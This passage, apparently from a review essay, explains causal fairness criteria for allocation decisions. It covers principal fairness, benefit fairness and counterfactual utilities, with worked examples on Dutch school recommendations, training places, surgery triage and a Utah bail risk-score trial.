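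Whether a compensating gap counts as fair therefore depends on which decision the auditor judges. If D is the upgrade, the teacher fails in both cases. If D is the final recommendation, the upgrades make the first case fairer and the second less fair. The final recommendation is the better choice because it determines which tracks are open to a child. But compensation can fail to help the children who receive it. If teachers had wrongly sent a smaller share of always-low immigrants than of always-low natives to the harder track in March, extra upgrades could equalize the rates only by misplacing more immigrants.

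### Evidence on the first recommendation

Official figures on provisional recommendations mostly cover more recent pupils. In *Monitor schooladvies en doorstroomtoets 2024-2025*, Vreeken, van Aarsen and van Eck (2026) report that 38% of pupils of low socioeconomic status scored above their provisional recommendation, compared with 14% of those of high status. This gap looks like strong evidence that teachers underrate poorer children.

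However, the gap largely disappears among pupils with the same provisional recommendation. Poorer children more often get vocational recommendations, which pupils of every background tend to outscore, while nobody can outscore a recommendation of vwo, the highest track. This does not show that the teachers were fair, because it holds constant the recommendation, which is the decision being audited. Judging their fairness requires comparing the recommendations that equally able children receive.

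Van Huizen (2021), in *Teacher bias or measurement error bias?*, notes that earlier studies made that comparison using test scores and found lower recommendations for poorer children than for richer ones with the same score. But test scores are noisy measures of ability. Suppose two groups average 540 and 530, and a fifth of the variation in scores within each group is due to luck. Of two children who score 540, the one from the second group has probably been luckier, and the best estimate of her true level is 538. A teacher who knew both children's true levels and based her advice on them would then seem biased against the second group.

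The evidence for compensation by origin is weaker. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a letter from the Dutch education ministry to parliament, reports that teachers underrate pupils of non-European origin more often than other pupils, mainly because more of them have low socioeconomic status. Within each status group, teachers do not underrate them more often. Yet schools upgrade eligible pupils of non-European origin more often than others. On these figures, the extra upgrades might offset a disadvantage linked to low socioeconomic status, but not one linked to origin.

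However, Vreeken and colleagues adjust for status using an official index of the risk that a child will underachieve, and this index is based partly on the parents' country of origin. Comparing children with the same index value may therefore remove part of the gap that the auditor wants to find.

Their figures for boys and girls show the opposite problem, in which equal upgrading leaves an earlier gap in place. In 2024–25, teachers provisionally recommended havo or higher to 48% of boys and 44% of girls. Schools then upgraded eligible boys and girls at almost the same rate, 71% and 72%. An audit of upgrades would find next to nothing, but the gap in final recommendations was still 3.4 points, down from 3.7. Girls' slightly lower test results do not fully explain it. (Boys and girls received similar recommendations before 2019–20, so this is less of a concern for the pupils whom Ichino and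 colleagues studied.)

To settle whether the gap for immigrants is compensation, researchers would need to follow a whole year group from the March recommendation to graduation, including the pupils who got the harder recommendation immediately. They could then compare immigrants' and natives' chances of a harder recommendation within each stratum, before and after the test. Dutch registers already record the recommendations, scores and diplomas. But researchers cannot learn from them how pupils who started with the harder recommendation would have done with the easier one, because no test score lowers a recommendation. Sorting those pupils into the helpable and always high strata would still require an assumption such as unconfoundedness.

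A more limited check needs only the pupils near the cutoffs. Researchers could compare the share of additional upgrades that led to a harder diploma among immigrants and among natives, which Ichino and colleagues do not report. If upgraded immigrants succeeded at least as often as upgraded natives, even though teachers upgraded a larger share of immigrants, that would support the view that teachers had underrated immigrants in March. A lower success rate among immigrants would be harder to interpret, because upgrading a larger share of a group usually means including weaker candidates.

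## Building a rule that meets the requirement, and what it costs

An audit examines past decisions, but an employment office writing a new rule for assigning training places could build principal fairness into the rule using standard optimization methods. The resulting rule usually helps fewer people, and can leave both groups worse off than another rule the office could have chosen.

### Turning the requirement into a constraint

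The office cannot simply give places to 60% of the helped stratum, because it does not know who is in it. Theorem 6 of Imai and Jiang gets around this by rewriting the award rate within a stratum as an average over people with known records. Let V be the recorded information that the rule uses, and δ(V) the chance of a place that the rule gives to someone with that record. Within each protected group,

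Pr(D = 1 | R = r, A) = E[w(V, A) × δ(V) | A],

where w(V, A) is the same kind of weight as in the Dane County study, calculated within each group: a person's principal score for stratum r divided by the group's average.

The formula is valid because the decision depends only on recorded information. This is true by design for a new rule, provided that caseworkers do not override the rule, but it is a questionable assumption in an audit. The office still has to estimate the principal scores, which requires monotonicity and either a randomized trial or past records that satisfy unconfoundedness.

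Once it has the scores, the office looks for the rule that helps the most people without exceeding the number of places, while keeping weighted award rates equal for the two groups in every stratum. Imai and Jiang suggest adding the weighted constraint to existing methods for fair machine learning. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that if the rule may use lotteries and there are finitely many kinds of applicant, the problem is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly even with many kinds of applicant. Their proof assumes the joint distribution of records and potential outcomes is known, but an office has only estimates of it.

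### Seventy places for two hundred applicants

Suppose the office has 70 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups. Its only useful information about each applicant is a score, either high or low. The course would help 60% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers find work. The others would not find work whether or not they took it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 50 people, 30 in the helped stratum | 20 people, 12 in the helped stratum |
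| Low score | 50 people, 10 in the helped stratum | 80 people, 16 in the helped stratum |
| Everyone | 100 people, 40 in the helped stratum | 100 people, 28 in the helped stratum |

The obvious rule gives places to all 70 people with high scores. It helps 42 of them, the most any rule can achieve with these records. But it gives places to 75% of the helped stratum in Group A (30 of 40) and only 43% in Group B (12 of 28). Among people who never succeed, it gives places to 33% in Group A and 11% in Group B.

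The office gives everyone with the same score the same decision, whatever their group, and a high score means the same in both groups. The rule therefore satisfies benefit fairness, which compares people with the same expected benefit. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) defines equal opportunity as giving people with the same recorded information the same chance of each decision, and the rule satisfies that too.

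It fails principal fairness because the score separates the strata differently in the two groups. Most people the course would help have high scores in Group A but low scores in Group B, where the office cannot tell them apart from the 64 low scorers the course would not help.

To equalize the rates, the office can choose a separate award rate for each kind of applicant: a₁ and a₀ for high and low scorers in Group A, and b₁ and b₀ in Group B. Theorem 6 gives the constraints:

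helped: 0.75a₁ + 0.25a₀ = 0.43b₁ + 0.57b₀

never succeeds: 0.33a₁ + 0.67a₀ = 0.11b₁ + 0.89b₀

places: 50a₁ + 50a₀ + 20b₁ + 80b₀ = 70

The best solution is:

| | Award rate | Places | People helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high score | 68.3% | 34.1 | 20.5 |
| Group A, low score | 4.9% | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Group B, high score | 100% | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| Group B, low score | 16.8% | 13.4 | 2.7 |

Averaged over the lotteries, the award rate in each group is now 52.4% for the helped stratum and 26.0% for people who never succeed. The rule helps an average of 35.7 people instead of 42.

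No fair rule can do better. If h is the common award rate in the helped stratum, which has 68 people, and n is the common rate among the 132 who never succeed, then 68h + 132n = 70, so a higher h means a lower n. The two fairness constraints imply that b₁, the award rate for high scorers in Group B, equals 2.8h − 1.8n. This rate therefore rises with h and reaches 100% when h is 52.4%, so h can't go any higher.

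The fair rule depends on group membership, since a high scorer in Group B is certain of a place but a high scorer in Group A is not. If the office had to use the same rates for both groups, it could meet the fairness requirement only by giving everyone the same chance, and this lottery would help 23.8 people. Using group membership can create legal as well as practical obstacles. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) explain that American law restricts decisions that explicitly use race or sex, and that in 2023 the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions.

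The rule's fairness also depends on how accurate the estimated scores are. If the course would actually help 30% of low scorers in Group B, not 20%, the same award rates would reach 45% of that group's helped stratum. The office would still be 8 points short of equality, despite the trade-off it made to achieve it.

### A rule that is better for both groups

Most of the fall from 42 to 35.7 comes from moving places to Group B, which some people would consider worthwhile. But part of it is pure waste. The fair rule turns away about 16 high scorers in Group A while giving 2.4 places to low scorers in the same group. Suppose that the office instead gave 36 places to high scorers in Group A and 34 to Group B, filling Group B's places with all 20 high scorers and 14 low scorers:

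| Rule | Places, A and B | Helped in A | Helped in B | Total helped | Largest gap within a stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All high scorers | 50 and 20 | 30.0 | 12.0 | 42.0 | 32 points |
| 36 places for A, 34 for B, high scorers first | 36 and 34 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 36.4 | 3 points |
| Best principally fair rule | 36.6 and 33.4 | 21.0 | 14.7 | 35.7 | 0 |
| Lottery | 35 and 35 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 23.8 | 0 |

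The second rule helps more people in both groups than the fair rule does, and it gives Group B more places. Economists say it Pareto dominates the fair rule, meaning that nobody who cares only about these results has a reason to prefer the fair one.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that this is normally the case. Their theorem concerns a decision-maker with a limited number of places and a group of people with preferences about who should get them. These people agree on whether admitting a given applicant is worthwhile and on how to rank applicants within each group, but they may disagree about how to weigh one group against another. A rule is "strongly Pareto dominated" if there is another rule, within the same limit on places, that all of them prefer.

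The theorem covers conditional principal fairness, and with it the ordinary version, which conditions on no characteristics. It says that for almost every joint distribution of records and potential outcomes, any rule satisfying the requirement is strongly Pareto dominated, under these conditions:

- The value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, so no sizeable set of applicants ties at exactly the same value.
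- Each group can contain applicants who are worth admitting.
- The characteristics W on which the requirement conditions take finitely many values, and every group can have members with each of those values.

The last condition excludes cases in which W determines the protected attribute, where the requirement rules nothing out anyway. "Almost every" allows for exceptions, but they are as rare as a dart hitting the exact centre of a board.

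The proof is a counting argument. A rule that isn't dominated must rank the applicants within each group and admit those above a threshold, so with two groups there are two thresholds to choose. Because the number of places is fixed, choosing one threshold determines the other. That single choice has to satisfy an equality in every stratum, and if there are two or more strata, it can do so only by coincidence.

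The training example shows such a coincidence. If each group were three times as large and there were 190 places, the office could give places to 100 of the 150 high scorers in Group A, all 60 high scorers in Group B, and 30 of the 240 low scorers in Group B. In both groups, the award rate would then be 50% in the helped stratum and 22% among people who never succeed. No other rule would dominate this one. With one more or one fewer place, every fair rule that filled all the places would be dominated.

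The training example has only two scores, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that such ties can matter. In a case they construct for counterfactual equalized odds, half of the applicants have exactly the same value to the college, but their records still help predict who would graduate. The college can vary the lottery among the tied applicants until the rates match, and can still do so if the distribution changes slightly. Many real scoring systems produce ties, but ties help only if the records contain information about outcomes that the score leaves out.

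### The college admissions simulations

Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 100,000 hypothetical applicants to a college that can admit half of them. About a third belong to a group that has had fewer educational opportunities, which lowers its members' preparation and test scores on average. The college sees only race and test score, and values both graduates and members of the disadvantaged group. For each causal fairness criterion in the simulation, the best rule that satisfied it was dominated, meaning that another rule produced more graduates and admitted more of the disadvantaged group.

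Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who include all four people who wrote the earlier paper, repeated the exercise with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them. The new simulation plots every rule that satisfies principal fairness, and none is on the frontier, the set of rules that no other rule dominates.

 

Both simulations measure success by how many admitted students graduate, including those who would have graduated from another college anyway. A college that cared about its own effect would count only the students it helps. The theorem holds for either choice, because it allows any measure of value that people agree on within each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also extend it to people who care about totals, such as a committee that values each additional disadvantaged student a little less than the one before.

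Neither result determines how large the loss must be. In the training example, the rule with 36 and 34 places helps only 0.7 more people than the fair rule. The remaining loss of 5.6 people comes from moving places to Group B, and the theorem does not establish whether that loss is too large.

But a fairness constraint does not always move places towards the disadvantaged group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues examine a programme for patients with complex medical needs, using synthetic data that closely resemble real hospital records. With about 1,000 places, choosing the patients most likely to have high medical costs enrolled 758 high-cost patients and 205 Black patients. Requiring equal enrolment rates among high-cost patients of each race reduced these figures to 747 and 113. Equal enrolment is a simpler criterion than principal fairness, but an office that imposes any fairness constraint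 should check which group gains from it.

### Is fairness worth the cost?

The theorem assumes that people judge a rule only by who gets the places. Someone who values equal treatment within strata for its own sake can reasonably prefer the fair rule. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that people may favour some procedures on principle, or because fair procedures build trust, but they object that supporters of formal criteria have often not explained why a particular criterion should be favoured for these reasons.

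Liu and colleagues include fairness in their definition of the frontier. They judge a rule by its accuracy for each of two groups and by the fairness gap between them. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule is at least as good on all three measures and better on one. A policymaker who values fairness may therefore choose a rule that would be dominated if only accuracy counted. If we judge the training rules similarly, by the number helped in each group and the largest gap within a stratum, the fair rule is no longer dominated, because every rule that helps more people in both groups has a gap.

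This defence works better for some strata than for others. If the office equalized rates only in the helped stratum, it could help 36.2 people, and no other rule would dominate this one. The gap among people who never succeed would be less than 4 points. Removing that gap would reduce the number of people helped by half a person, and would only equalize access to places that would not help them succeed. Some offices might still want this, for instance if the course pays an allowance, but it is hard to see why all of them should.

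Wilms and Heitz (2026) explain in *Fairness vs Performance* why a single equality is so much easier to satisfy. They study rules that trade a decision-maker's goals against one fairness score, which compares the groups' average benefit, either overall or among people with the same outcome or decision. The best rules are always thresholds on the probability of success, set separately for each group. The rule that equalizes only the helped stratum has this form, except that the office must draw lots among people with the same score. The fully fair rule isn't a threshold rule, because in Group A it draws lots among high scorers and also among low scorers.

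A threshold rule is not always sensible, though. Wilms and Heitz show that for some fairness scores, the best rule selects people below a threshold instead of those above it. For example, an office that had to equalize success rates among its trainees might pick weaker applicants from the stronger group.

The office could also accept a small gap. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025), which concerns equal chances of treatment rather than strata, distinguishes two ways to set priorities. The first, which the paper uses, is to find the most valuable rule that meets a fairness constraint. The second is to find the fairest rule among those that are not dominated. In the training example, the first approach leads to the fair rule and the second to a rule very close to the one with 36 and 34 places.

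Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that their critique also applies in spirit to approximate constraints. It has less force here because a tolerance of 3 points is enough to admit a rule that no other rule dominates. A tolerance of 10 points would let the office help 38 people, with 40 places for Group A and 30 for Group B. The office would have to defend its choice of tolerance, but it would at least state openly how much equality it was giving up and for what.

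### Using the requirement as an audit

Imai and Jiang propose principal fairness for both evaluating decisions and designing rules, but an office can use it only for evaluation. The office might adopt the rule that helps 42 people, measure the 32-point gap in the helped stratum, and investigate the cause.

Given the theorem, we should expect such an audit to find a gap even when the decision-maker uses the available information well, because almost every undominated rule violates principal fairness. A gap is not by itself a sign of discrimination, and finding no gap may even mean that the decision-maker is wasting places. To judge the decision-maker, we need to know how large the gap is and where it comes from.

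A large gap can still be a useful warning, because an office may be responsible for how little it knows. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a bank that estimates an applicant's default risk from postcode alone. Black and white applicants with the same score default equally often, so the scores look fair, but the bank has ignored the information that would identify creditworthy people in poor districts. An employment office could disadvantage Group B in the same way by recording too little about its members, whether deliberately or through carelessness.

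### Better information, and about whom

The conflict comes from information missing from the score, so better records can reduce it. Suppose the office interviews the 80 low scorers in Group B and finds 20 who each have a 60% chance of being helped by the course. Of the remaining 60, it would help only 4. The best rule without a fairness constraint still helps 42 people, but the best fair rule now helps 37.6, so the gap between them falls from 6.3 people to 4.4.

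Interviewing more people in Group B alone would make the conflict worse. If the office learned exactly whom the course would help in Group B, it could help 53.2 people by giving places to all 28 of them and to 42 high scorers in Group A. The best fair rule would still help only 37.6. Group A's records would be less informative than Group B's, and to match Group A's rates, the office would have to turn away about 12 people in Group B it knew it could help and give about 18 places there to people it knew the course wouldn't help. Few people would defend that rule. The conflict would disappear if the office had perfect information about both groups. It could then help all 68 people in the helped stratum and leave two places empty.

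No real office will have perfect information. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that a short list of characteristics often provides most of the predictive power, so each addition to the data tends to help less. Past decisions also limit what an office can learn. If a college has only admitted applicants from certain schools, it has no record of how applicants from other schools would have done, and its predictions for them will be less accurate. An office that has rarely trained members of Group B has the same problem, and may need to offer some places by lottery to find out whom the course helps.

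## Using average benefit or stratum-based utilities instead

The office's attempt to build a fair rule depended on principal scores, which depend on monotonicity. An office that doubts monotonicity can still consider how its decisions affect people. It could compare applicants by how much the course would raise their chances on average, or it could assign a value to each decision in each stratum and look for a rule with a high average value. A randomized trial provides everything the first option needs, but it is enough for the second only if the values satisfy a certain equation.

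### Equal treatment at equal expected benefit

Plecko and Bareinboim define the benefit of a decision, for people with recorded characteristics x, as

Δ(x) = Pr(Y(1) = 1 | X = x) − Pr(Y(0) = 1 | X = x),

where X includes the protected attribute. If 50% of people with a certain record would find work with the course and 30% without it, their benefit is 20 points. Benefit fairness requires that

Pr(D | Δ, A) = Pr(D | Δ).

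In other words, people with the same expected benefit Δ should be equally likely to get a place, whatever their group. The formula is the same as for principal fairness, with Δ in place of the stratum R. An office can estimate Δ from a trial, or from records that satisfy unconfoundedness.

When places are limited, a simple procedure satisfies the requirement:

1. Estimate the benefit for every kind of applicant.
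2. If there are enough places for everyone with a positive benefit, give them all a place and stop.
3. Otherwise, start with the applicants who have the highest benefit and work down until the places run out.
4. If the last few places fall among applicants with equal benefit, draw lots, with the same odds for each group.

In the earlier example with 200 applicants, the expected benefit was 60 points for high scorers and 20 for low scorers. If the office had 80 places instead of 70, all 70 high scorers would get one, and the 130 low scorers would draw lots for the other 10. About 4 of those 10 would go to Group A and 6 to Group B.

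Plecko and Bareinboim prove that no other rule with the same number of places produces more successes. An office can therefore satisfy benefit fairness without losing any successes, whereas principal fairness usually forces it to adopt a rule that another rule dominates. But benefit fairness is a weak requirement, which Plecko and Bareinboim call minimal. It rules out nothing if the groups have no level of benefit in common. Suppose the office had not recorded any scores. It would estimate a benefit of 40 points for everyone in Group A and 28 points for everyone in Group B, and the procedure would give all 70 places to Group A. The office would still satisfy benefit fairness, because nobody in Group B would have the same estimated benefit as anyone in Group A.

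### Choosing patients for surgery

Plecko and Bareinboim's main example is a hospital that can operate on half of its cancer patients. Each patient has a severity score from 0 to 1, and surgery raises their chance of surviving two years by a third of that score, for men and women alike. Average severity is 2/3 among the men and 1/3 among the women. The hospital operates on everyone with a severity above 1/2, which is 75% of the men and 25% of the women.

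This rule satisfies benefit fairness because sex makes no difference among equally ill patients, but it fails principal fairness. Among patients whom surgery would save, the hospital operates on 7/8 of the men and 1/2 of the women. Among patients who would survive either way, the model implies rates of about 70% for men and 21% for women. Surgery never kills anyone in this example, so monotonicity holds. The two criteria disagree even though the strata rates can be estimated.

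Plecko and Bareinboim argue that principal fairness takes the viewpoint of an oracle. If an oracle could identify 100 men and 100 women whom surgery would save, a hospital that can perform only 100 operations could choose 50 of each. Real clinicians see only severity, so they face the same trade-off as the employment office. To equalize the rates, they would have to turn away very ill men in favour of women with less to gain.

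### Why one group benefits more

After finding that men benefit more, Plecko and Bareinboim use a causal diagram to divide the gaps in treatment and benefit into three parts. The direct part is the effect of sex with everything else held fixed. The indirect part runs through characteristics that sex influences, such as severity. The "spurious" part comes from characteristics associated with sex but not caused by it. In the surgery example, women are 50 points less likely to have an operation and their average benefit is 11 points lower, and both gaps run entirely through severity.

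The clinicians then discover that women have regular screening tests, so doctors find their cancers earlier. They decide that the resulting difference in benefit is unfair, and work out how ill each woman would have been if severity had the same distribution among women as among men. A woman with a severity of 0.29 is about halfway up the women's ranking, so they assign her the severity of a man halfway up the men's ranking, which is 0.71. The hospital selects patients by the benefit calculated from these adjusted severities.

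Plecko and Bareinboim also describe a second approach, which uses patients' real benefits but limits the gap between the sexes' treatment rates, in their example to 20 points. The results below apply their model to a hospital with 500 men, 500 women and 500 operations:

| Rule | Men who have surgery | Women who have surgery | Patients saved by surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest benefit first | 75% | 25% | 125 |
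| Gap limited to 20 points | 60% | 40% | 122 |
| Women's severity adjusted | 50% | 50% | 116 |

The adjusted rule is hard to defend because it gives women operations as if their illness were more advanced than it is, and nine more patients die. Early diagnosis is an advantage, so surgeons do not need to compensate women for it. Limiting the gap causes fewer extra deaths, but it breaks benefit fairness, since a woman whose chances would rise by 15 points gets an operation and a man with the same expected benefit does not. The decomposition is useful even if a hospital rejects both adjustments, because a gap caused by late diagnosis is a reason to screen more men.

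Plecko and Bareinboim also apply these tools to the records of 50,827 intensive care patients in Boston, of whom doctors put 10.6% on a ventilator. They measure the outcome as how far a patient's blood oxygen fell short of a stable level over the following three hours. Doctors ventilated men 2.2 percentage points more often than women, and 1.6 points of this was a direct effect of sex. Women were less likely to get a ventilator at every level of estimated benefit. Allocating the same number of ventilators by estimated benefit would reduce the gap to 0.9 points.

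Plecko and Bareinboim are right to be cautious and say that this indicates a possible bias. Their analysis adjusts for age and three measures of illness, but doctors at the bedside know much more, so unconfoundedness is doubtful.

### What an average benefit hides

The average benefit is only the share of people helped minus the share harmed. In the training lottery, a benefit of 20 points could mean that the course helps 20% of applicants and harms none, or that it helps 50% and harms 30%.

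Suppose the first description is true of Group A and the second of Group B, and the office trains 50 people chosen at random from 100 in each. Benefit fairness holds. In Group A, 10 people find work because of the course and nobody misses out on a job because of it. In Group B, 25 people find work because of the course, but 15 others would have had a job without it. Each group has 10 more people in work, so an office that cares only about total employment will see no difference.

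Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, mention a similar case from earlier work, in which a treatment has the same average effect on men and women but is safe for women and harmful for some men. They consider it ethically problematic to adopt such a treatment without noticing the difference.

The average benefit also doesn't show where people start. An applicant whose chance of finding work would rise from 10% to 30% has the same benefit as one whose chance would rise from 70% to 90%. An office that wanted to give priority to the first applicant would need to look at both the starting and final chances, not just the difference. It could estimate both from a trial, so this second problem, unlike the first, is easy to fix.

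### Counting harm more heavily than missed benefit

Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, link this view to the medical principle "do no harm", and express it by assigning a value to treatment in each stratum. Let g be the value of helping someone, l the loss from harming someone, and c the cost of the treatment itself. Compared with doing nothing, treatment is then worth

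- helped: g − c
- harmed: −l − c
- always succeeds or never succeeds: −c.

An ordinary utility depends only on the decision and the outcome. It assigns the same value to a patient whom the treatment killed and one who would have died anyway, because both had the treatment and died. A stratum-based utility can assign them different values, and it allows l to be larger than g.

But giving harm extra weight can lead to more deaths. If a drug would save 30% of patients and kill 20%, a doctor who counts harm twice as heavily as benefit will refuse to use it, and 10 more patients in every 100 will die. The weighting also needs a default. Surgery is naturally seen as an action and no surgery as the default, but it is less clear whether a judge who releases an arrestee has acted or merely refrained from detaining him. An offence that detention would have prevented counts as a harm if release is the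 action, but as a missed benefit if detention is the action.

There is also a problem of measurement. For people with characteristics x, the average value of treatment is

g × Δ(x) − (l − g) × (share harmed) − c.

If l = g, the middle term disappears and only the average benefit matters. Otherwise the answer depends on the share harmed, which a trial does not determine. The table applies this to 100 applicants in the training lottery, in which 60% found work with a place and 40% without one. It sets the cost at zero and the value of helping one person at 1:

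| Harmed | Helped | Value if harm and benefit count equally | Value if harm counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | +20 | +20 |
| 10 | 30 | +20 | 0 |
| 30 | 50 | +20 | −40 |
| 40 | 60 | +20 | −60 |

With equal weights, the course is worth running. With triple weight on harm, its value could be anything from −60 to +20.

Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest choosing the rule that makes the worst possible loss, compared with some alternative, as small as possible. The decision can depend on which alternative is used. Compared with training nobody, training these applicants could lose as much as 60, so a cautious office would refuse them. Compared with training everybody, refusing them could forgo a gain of as much as 20, so the office would train them. The third alternative is the decision that someone who knew the share harmed would make. Compared with that, training could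 lose as much as 60 and refusing as much as 20, so the office should refuse.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real data on right heart catheterization, an invasive test for seriously ill patients. The recommended rules varied substantially with the weight given to harm and the alternative used for comparison. Rules that limited how many patients might die because of the test did less to limit how many might die from not having it.

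### Which values a trial can support

Koch and Imai worked out exactly which values avoid this problem, in a paper that first appeared in 2025. They use losses instead of utilities, and call the average loss from following a rule its "risk". A loss is additive if it has the form

ℓ(d; Y(1), Y(0)) = w₁(d, Y(1)) + w₀(d, Y(0)) + h(Y(1), Y(0)).

Each of the first two terms depends on the decision and only one potential outcome. The last term can combine the potential outcomes in any way but cannot depend on the decision. All three can vary with a person's recorded characteristics.

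Their theorem assumes strong ignorability, which is unconfoundedness plus the condition that every kind of person has some chance of receiving each decision. Under that assumption, the difference in risk between any two rules is identified if and only if the loss is additive. An office needs only this difference to choose the better rule. The risk itself is identified only if the loss can be written without h.

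A small thought experiment shows why the condition is necessary when there are two decisions and two outcomes. Take one applicant who always succeeds and one who never succeeds, and replace them with one who is helped and one who is harmed. In both pairs, exactly one person would succeed with training and exactly one would succeed without it, so no trial could detect the switch. If the data are to settle whether training is worthwhile, the switch must not change its value. Writing v for the value of training someone in a given stratum, we need

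v(helped) + v(harmed) = v(always succeeds) + v(never succeeds).

With the values from Ben-Michael and colleagues, this becomes g − l − 2c = −2c, so g must equal l, and the equation does not hold if harm gets any extra weight.

An office that tried to keep the extra weight by changing the other values could set v at +1 for people who are helped, −3 for those who are harmed and −1 for everyone else, which satisfies the equation. But the course would then be worth −60 per 100 applicants in every row of the table above, including the row in which it harms nobody, so the office would have replaced a concern about harm with a general reluctance to train people.

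The equation also shows why average benefit is the natural substitute for strata. Counting +1 for each person helped and −1 for each person harmed satisfies it, but counting only the people helped, as principal fairness requires for the award rate in that stratum, does not. Monotonicity avoids the problem because it means no one is harmed, which makes the switch impossible. Koch and Imai prove that if outcomes are yes or no and monotonicity holds, every loss is additive for any number of possible decisions.

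### Why the number of options matters

With two possible decisions, additive losses add nothing to ordinary ones when it comes to ranking rules. Suppose a judge assigns a loss of 1 to each released person who offends, and a loss of r, for regret, to each detained person who would not have offended if released. This loss refers to something that nobody observes. Now consider a second judge who feels no regret but charges r for every detention and 1 + r for every offence after release:

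| | First judge: release | First judge: detain | Second judge: release | Second judge: detain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would offend if released | 1 | 0 | 1 + r | r |
| Would not offend if released | 0 | r | 0 | r |

Both judges rate detention as better by 1 in the first row and worse by r in the second, so they will agree about every choice between two rules, although they may give different reasons. Koch and Imai prove that every additive loss with two decisions has an ordinary equivalent of this kind.

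A third option can change this. Koch and Imai give an example in which a judge can release an arrestee, release him under supervision or detain him, and detention prevents all offences. In their invented population, 20% would never offend, 25% would offend only if released without supervision, 20% would offend only under supervision, and 35% would offend unless detained. An offence costs 1, supervision costs 0.03 and detention costs 0.3. The average loss from applying one decision to everyone is

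release: 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60

supervision: 0.20 + 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.58

detention: 0.30.

Detention is best by a wide margin. Now add a regret of r for each milder option that would have been enough for a detained person, and of r/10 for supervising someone who would not have offended if simply released. Release would have been enough for 40% of people and supervision for 45%, so the losses become

release: 0.60

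supervision: 0.58 + 0.04r

detention: 0.30 + 0.85r.

Detention is now best only if r is below about 0.35. Supervision is best from there up to 0.5, and release is best above that. The loss is additive, so a trial of the three options would provide everything needed for this calculation.

No ordinary loss can reproduce these preferences in every population. With two options, the regret about not releasing someone can be rewritten as a bonus for release, but with three, the bonus would have to be r when the judge compares release with detention and r/10 when he compares it with supervision. Even with three options, some regrets can still be rewritten as ordinary losses, and some concerns still can't be measured. For example, if the judge also wanted an extra penalty for offences that supervision would have prevented, the loss would depend on two potential outcomes together and would no longer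 be additive.

### Triage scores and the Utah experiment

In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) apply additive utilities to bail decisions. A conventional risk score predicts only what an arrestee will do if released, so it cannot distinguish preventable arrestees from risky ones. A triage score is meant to account for the outcome under every available decision. The paper sets out a framework for such scores but does not build one for courts to use.

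The data come from a trial of the same risk score that judges saw in Dane County, run in four Utah counties. Researchers randomly assigned whether each defendant's judge saw the score. The analysis covers 9,855 first arrests. Judges could choose release without bail, low cash bail, high cash bail or detention without bail.

Unconfoundedness is more believable in Utah than in Dane County because the researchers obtained the same material the judges used. There was no hearing, so judges decided from a file containing the charges, the arresting officer's affidavit, any criminal history they looked up and, in half the cases, the score.

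An affidavit is a paragraph or two of text, which a statistical model cannot use as it uses age. Imai and colleagues had an open-source language model reproduce each affidavit word for word and recorded the numbers it computed internally. They then trained a second neural network to compress these numbers into a shorter list that helps predict both the judge's decision and the arrestee's later behaviour, and adjusted for that list along with the other records. The method assumes that the compression keeps everything in the affidavit that matters for both the decision and the behaviour. This assumption is hard to check, but ignoring the affidavits would require a stronger one.

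Seeing the score made judges more lenient. The published counts imply that they released about 18% of arrestees without bail when they did not see it and 24% when they did. The share of arrestees rearrested within two years was about 16% without the score and 17% with it, a difference well within sampling error. Taken at face value, these figures mean the score led to 53 fewer cash bail decisions and 8 more rearrests per 1,000 arrestees. In that case, the score was worthwhile if imposing cash bail on someone is at least about a sixth as bad as a rearrest.

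Imai and colleagues compare the two groups over a wide range of utilities, for rearrests, violent rearrests and missed court dates. They vary three numbers:

- c, the cost of imposing cash bail
- k, the cost of an offence committed after cash bail, where an offence after release costs 1
- r, the regret for imposing bail on someone who would not have offended if released.

The analysis also includes a regret of r × k for releasing someone who would not have offended on bail. As c increases, decisions made with the score are better over a larger range of utilities, as one would expect when the score makes judges more lenient. A small regret also tends to favour the score, but larger amounts add little. For some utilities, the data do not show whether decisions were better with or without the score.

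A judge who releases a safe arrestee incurs the last kind of regret even though no offence follows, because bail would also have led to no offence. Ideally, the judge would incur this regret only when the released person offends, but such a penalty would depend on both potential outcomes together, which additivity does not allow.

A more serious limitation is that the reported results reduce the judges' four options to two, release and cash bail. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that additive utilities then have ordinary equivalents. Under their assumptions, someone who feels regret ranks decisions exactly as someone who feels none but sets the cost of bail at

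(c + r × (1 − k)) / (1 + r).

With c = 0.2, k = 0.5 and r = 0.5, for example, the cost is 0.3. Changing the cost assigned to cash bail would therefore produce the same differences that Imai and colleagues attribute to regret. The conventional risk score framework corresponds to k = 0, so moving from it to triage scores here means counting offences committed after cash bail. This change is sensible but does not require counterfactual utilities. An analysis of all four options could have shown what those utilities add.

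With only two options, randomization is enough to compare judges with and without the score, as it was in Dane County. The affidavits matter more for the paper's other exercise, a search for the best simple rule a court could follow, in the form of a decision tree with at most two questions about each arrestee. Following that rule would often mean much less cash bail than the judges imposed, but the amount depends heavily on the chosen utilities.

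None of this measures fairness between groups. The sample is 55% non-white and 25% female, but the analysis only adjusts for race and sex, and its results are averages over everyone. Two sets of decisions can have the same average utility even if one imposes most of its unnecessary bail on people of one race. The method also doesn't prevent the decision tree from using race or sex.

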